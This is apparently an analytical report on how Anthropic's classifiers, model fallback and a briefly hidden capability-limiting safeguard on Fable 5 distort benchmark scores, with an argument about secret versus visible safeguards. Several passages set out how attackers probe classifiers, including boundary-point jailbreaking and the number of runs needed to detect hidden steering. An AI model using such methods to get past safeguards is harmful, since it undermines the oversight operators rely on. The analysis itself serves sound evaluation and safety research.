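Outsiders can see from the log of blocks that the safeguard acted on 2.8% of responses, but not that ten of the 28 blocks were mistakes. To find that out, they would have to read the withheld text, which the operator could show to approved reviewers.

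Twenty harmful responses are also too few to measure the detector well. If it catches 18 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 200 harmful responses, the margin would shrink to about four percentage points either way, but finding that many in this traffic would take about 10,000 responses. Operators can reach 200 sooner by adding known harmful prompts, as long as they report those results separately from the rates on live traffic.

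### What outsiders measured in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Most evaluators used the developer interface, which refused flagged requests unless the evaluator turned on fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators therefore had to decide whether an answer from Opus should count towards Fable's score.

Vals AI turned fallback on because Fable refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranks the model first on the Vals Index, the firm's overall score, with about 75%. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. The much larger drop mentioned earlier, from 93.18% to 55.56%, was on a single science test, GPQA Diamond. An overall score can therefore hide the effect of a safeguard that blocks a large share of the questions in one subject.

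If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Fable's was lower because it refused questions, not because it knew little science. The difference of 37.62 points is then the share of questions that Opus answered correctly after Fable refused. The two models together got another 6.82% wrong. If all those mistakes were Fable's, it answered 62.38% of the questions and got 89% of them right. If they were all Opus's, Fable answered 55.56% and made no mistakes. Fable therefore refused between 38% and 44% of the test and got between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered right.

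Vals AI gave more detail when it tested Fable 5.1 in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the number of tasks that used a fallback, which makes it possible to calculate the last two columns here:

| Test | Score with fallback | Fallback counted as failure | Tasks with fallback | Passed without fallback | Passed with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
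| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 42% of the tasks it did alone, far above either published score. It might have done worse on the rest, since the classifiers may have flagged the harder tasks.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, evaluated Fable 5 before its release and scored it 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, the combined score was 53%, with fallback on 9% of questions. On the questions Fable answered itself, it scored between about 48% (if Opus got all the others right) and about 58% (if Opus got none right). Opus alone scored less than 46% on the whole test. Fable was therefore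 probably better even without Opus's help, unless the questions it refused were unusually hard.

The fallback rate varied with the subject. In Artificial Analysis's June 2026 results, it was only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks, and Anthropic's "under 5%" is a share of sessions, so these three figures can't be compared directly.

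### Separating two models in one score

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable ran in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards refused about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6%. Sun and colleagues report a combined rate of 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the programming tool Codex.

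These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus, the combined rate would be about 21.0%, but a rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. The 35% may include tasks that the evaluators left out of the diverted group.

The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is also weak evidence of how much the safeguard reduced performance. The public test set has only 152 tasks, so chance could easily produce a gap of five points, and the two groups contain different tasks. A fair comparison would run Fable's underlying model on the diverted tasks with the safeguard off.

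That model exists as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't release it to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* compares it with Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, a programming test whose tasks Fable's classifiers block. Mythos scored between 84% and 93%, and Opus between 79% and 88%. Anyone who ran this test on Fable with fallback would have measured Opus. According to the post, it would be better if every score came with the percentage of tasks that triggered a safeguard.

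Accounts also differ on when the classifiers act. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes the classifiers as screening each prompt, so that a flagged prompt never reaches Fable. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that a refusal can come before any output or partway through a response. The documentation is more recent and covers several models, so it may not describe the launch version exactly.

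LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes biology tests in which most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The classifier may have stopped a response in progress, or it may have blocked a later request that contained data the model had just opened. On long tasks, a tester might not be able to tell which happened. Testers should record refusals for each request, since a task that ends with Opus may include a lot of work by Fable.

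### Tests that go out of date

Operators can adjust a safeguard at any time without changing the model's name. The AI company Mercor retested Fable 5 after Anthropic put it back online in July with an added classifier. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, the model's score for diagnosing software faults fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score for connecting software systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. It solved 243 of 480 office-style agent tasks, compared with 246 before. The large drop in fault diagnosis fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more harmless debugging requests. Averaging the June and July results would give a score that described neither version.

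Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning tests use secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable under those terms. Such a rule helps an operator investigate misuse, but evaluators may need an exemption to keep their questions secret.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Testers could at least find these refusals and switches in their logs, but the hidden safeguard that weakened Fable's answers about frontier model development at launch left no trace there. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that in its launch post, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered, and promised to tell users about every switch. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page report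 on the model's safety.

The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (retraining only a small set of a model's parameters) as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

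Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would work even against those most willing to break the terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. These objections are mostly to the restriction itself,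 so making it visible doesn't address them.

The secrecy lasted about two days before Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card and added a list of the changes, so readers can see that an earlier version described a different safeguard.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

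Anthropic's argument that people can probe a visible safeguard was partly about time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explains that a robust visible safeguard takes time to get right, and that it wanted to release the model quickly.

Some automated attacks depend on visible flags. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. If the safeguard makes answers worse without showing a flag, the attacker has to work out whether a bad answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake.

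This delays an attacker less when steering makes the answers much worse. Suppose the model normally solves a programming problem 80% of the time, and the attacker knows this. If steering lowers the rate to 50%, the attacker needs about 20 runs per prompt to detect it fairly reliably. If steering lowers the rate only to 75%, the attacker needs almost 600 runs, but steering that weak hardly reduces what the attacker can do.

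An attacker who doesn't know the normal rate has a harder time working out the pattern. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader expected China to work it out within hours, but another doubted that someone who had never seen the unrestricted model could do so easily. Honest evaluators have the same difficulty, often with less time and money.

The post also asks why, if secrecy makes a safeguard more robust, Anthropic didn't use a secret safeguard against hacking, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that Anthropic had already been testing and improving its visible classifiers for dangerous subjects for over a year, whereas the restriction on model development was new.

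The post argues against secrecy because users can't report false positives they don't know about. Anthropic would then lose that information and much of the pressure it needs to improve the classifier, and the restriction could grow without outsiders noticing. The author's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

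Their uncertainty was reasonable even if the safeguard rarely acted. Suppose it affects 1% of a researcher's requests and raises the chance of a poor answer on those requests from 5% to 50%. It would then have been active for only about 9% of the poor answers, so the researcher would usually be wrong to blame it but could not rule it out.

Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean users see more false positives. One commenter on the post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified. The switch was probably a false positive, and it shows how little users can tell from an answer's quality about whether a safeguard acted.

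### What evaluators need to know

Anthropic had disclosed the invisible safeguard's purpose, possible methods and expected reach. The disclosure was enough to start a public argument, but evaluators couldn't use it to correct a test score because they also needed to know which responses the safeguard had changed. Random testing wouldn't have identified those responses, since at a rate of 0.03%, someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had only a 26% chance of triggering the safeguard even once.

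A test of AI research skills, however, might have triggered the safeguard constantly. Vals AI's RSI Index is such a test, with five tasks in which a model develops language models by itself. In September, Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. If a hidden safeguard had been weakening the answers, this score would have understated how well the model could do AI research. People who use such tests to judge how soon AI could speed up its own development would then have underestimated the risk that Anthropic gave as a reason for the safeguard.

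An operator who still wants to deny attackers immediate feedback could report each intervention after a delay. Users could then complain about false positives, and evaluators could correct their scores. With a one-day delay, an attack that needs 1,000 rounds of feedback would take almost three years, although an attacker with many accounts could try more prompts in each round. Before the report arrives, an honest user might act on a weakened answer, so the operator should tell users at the outset that some answers may be affected and when they will find out.
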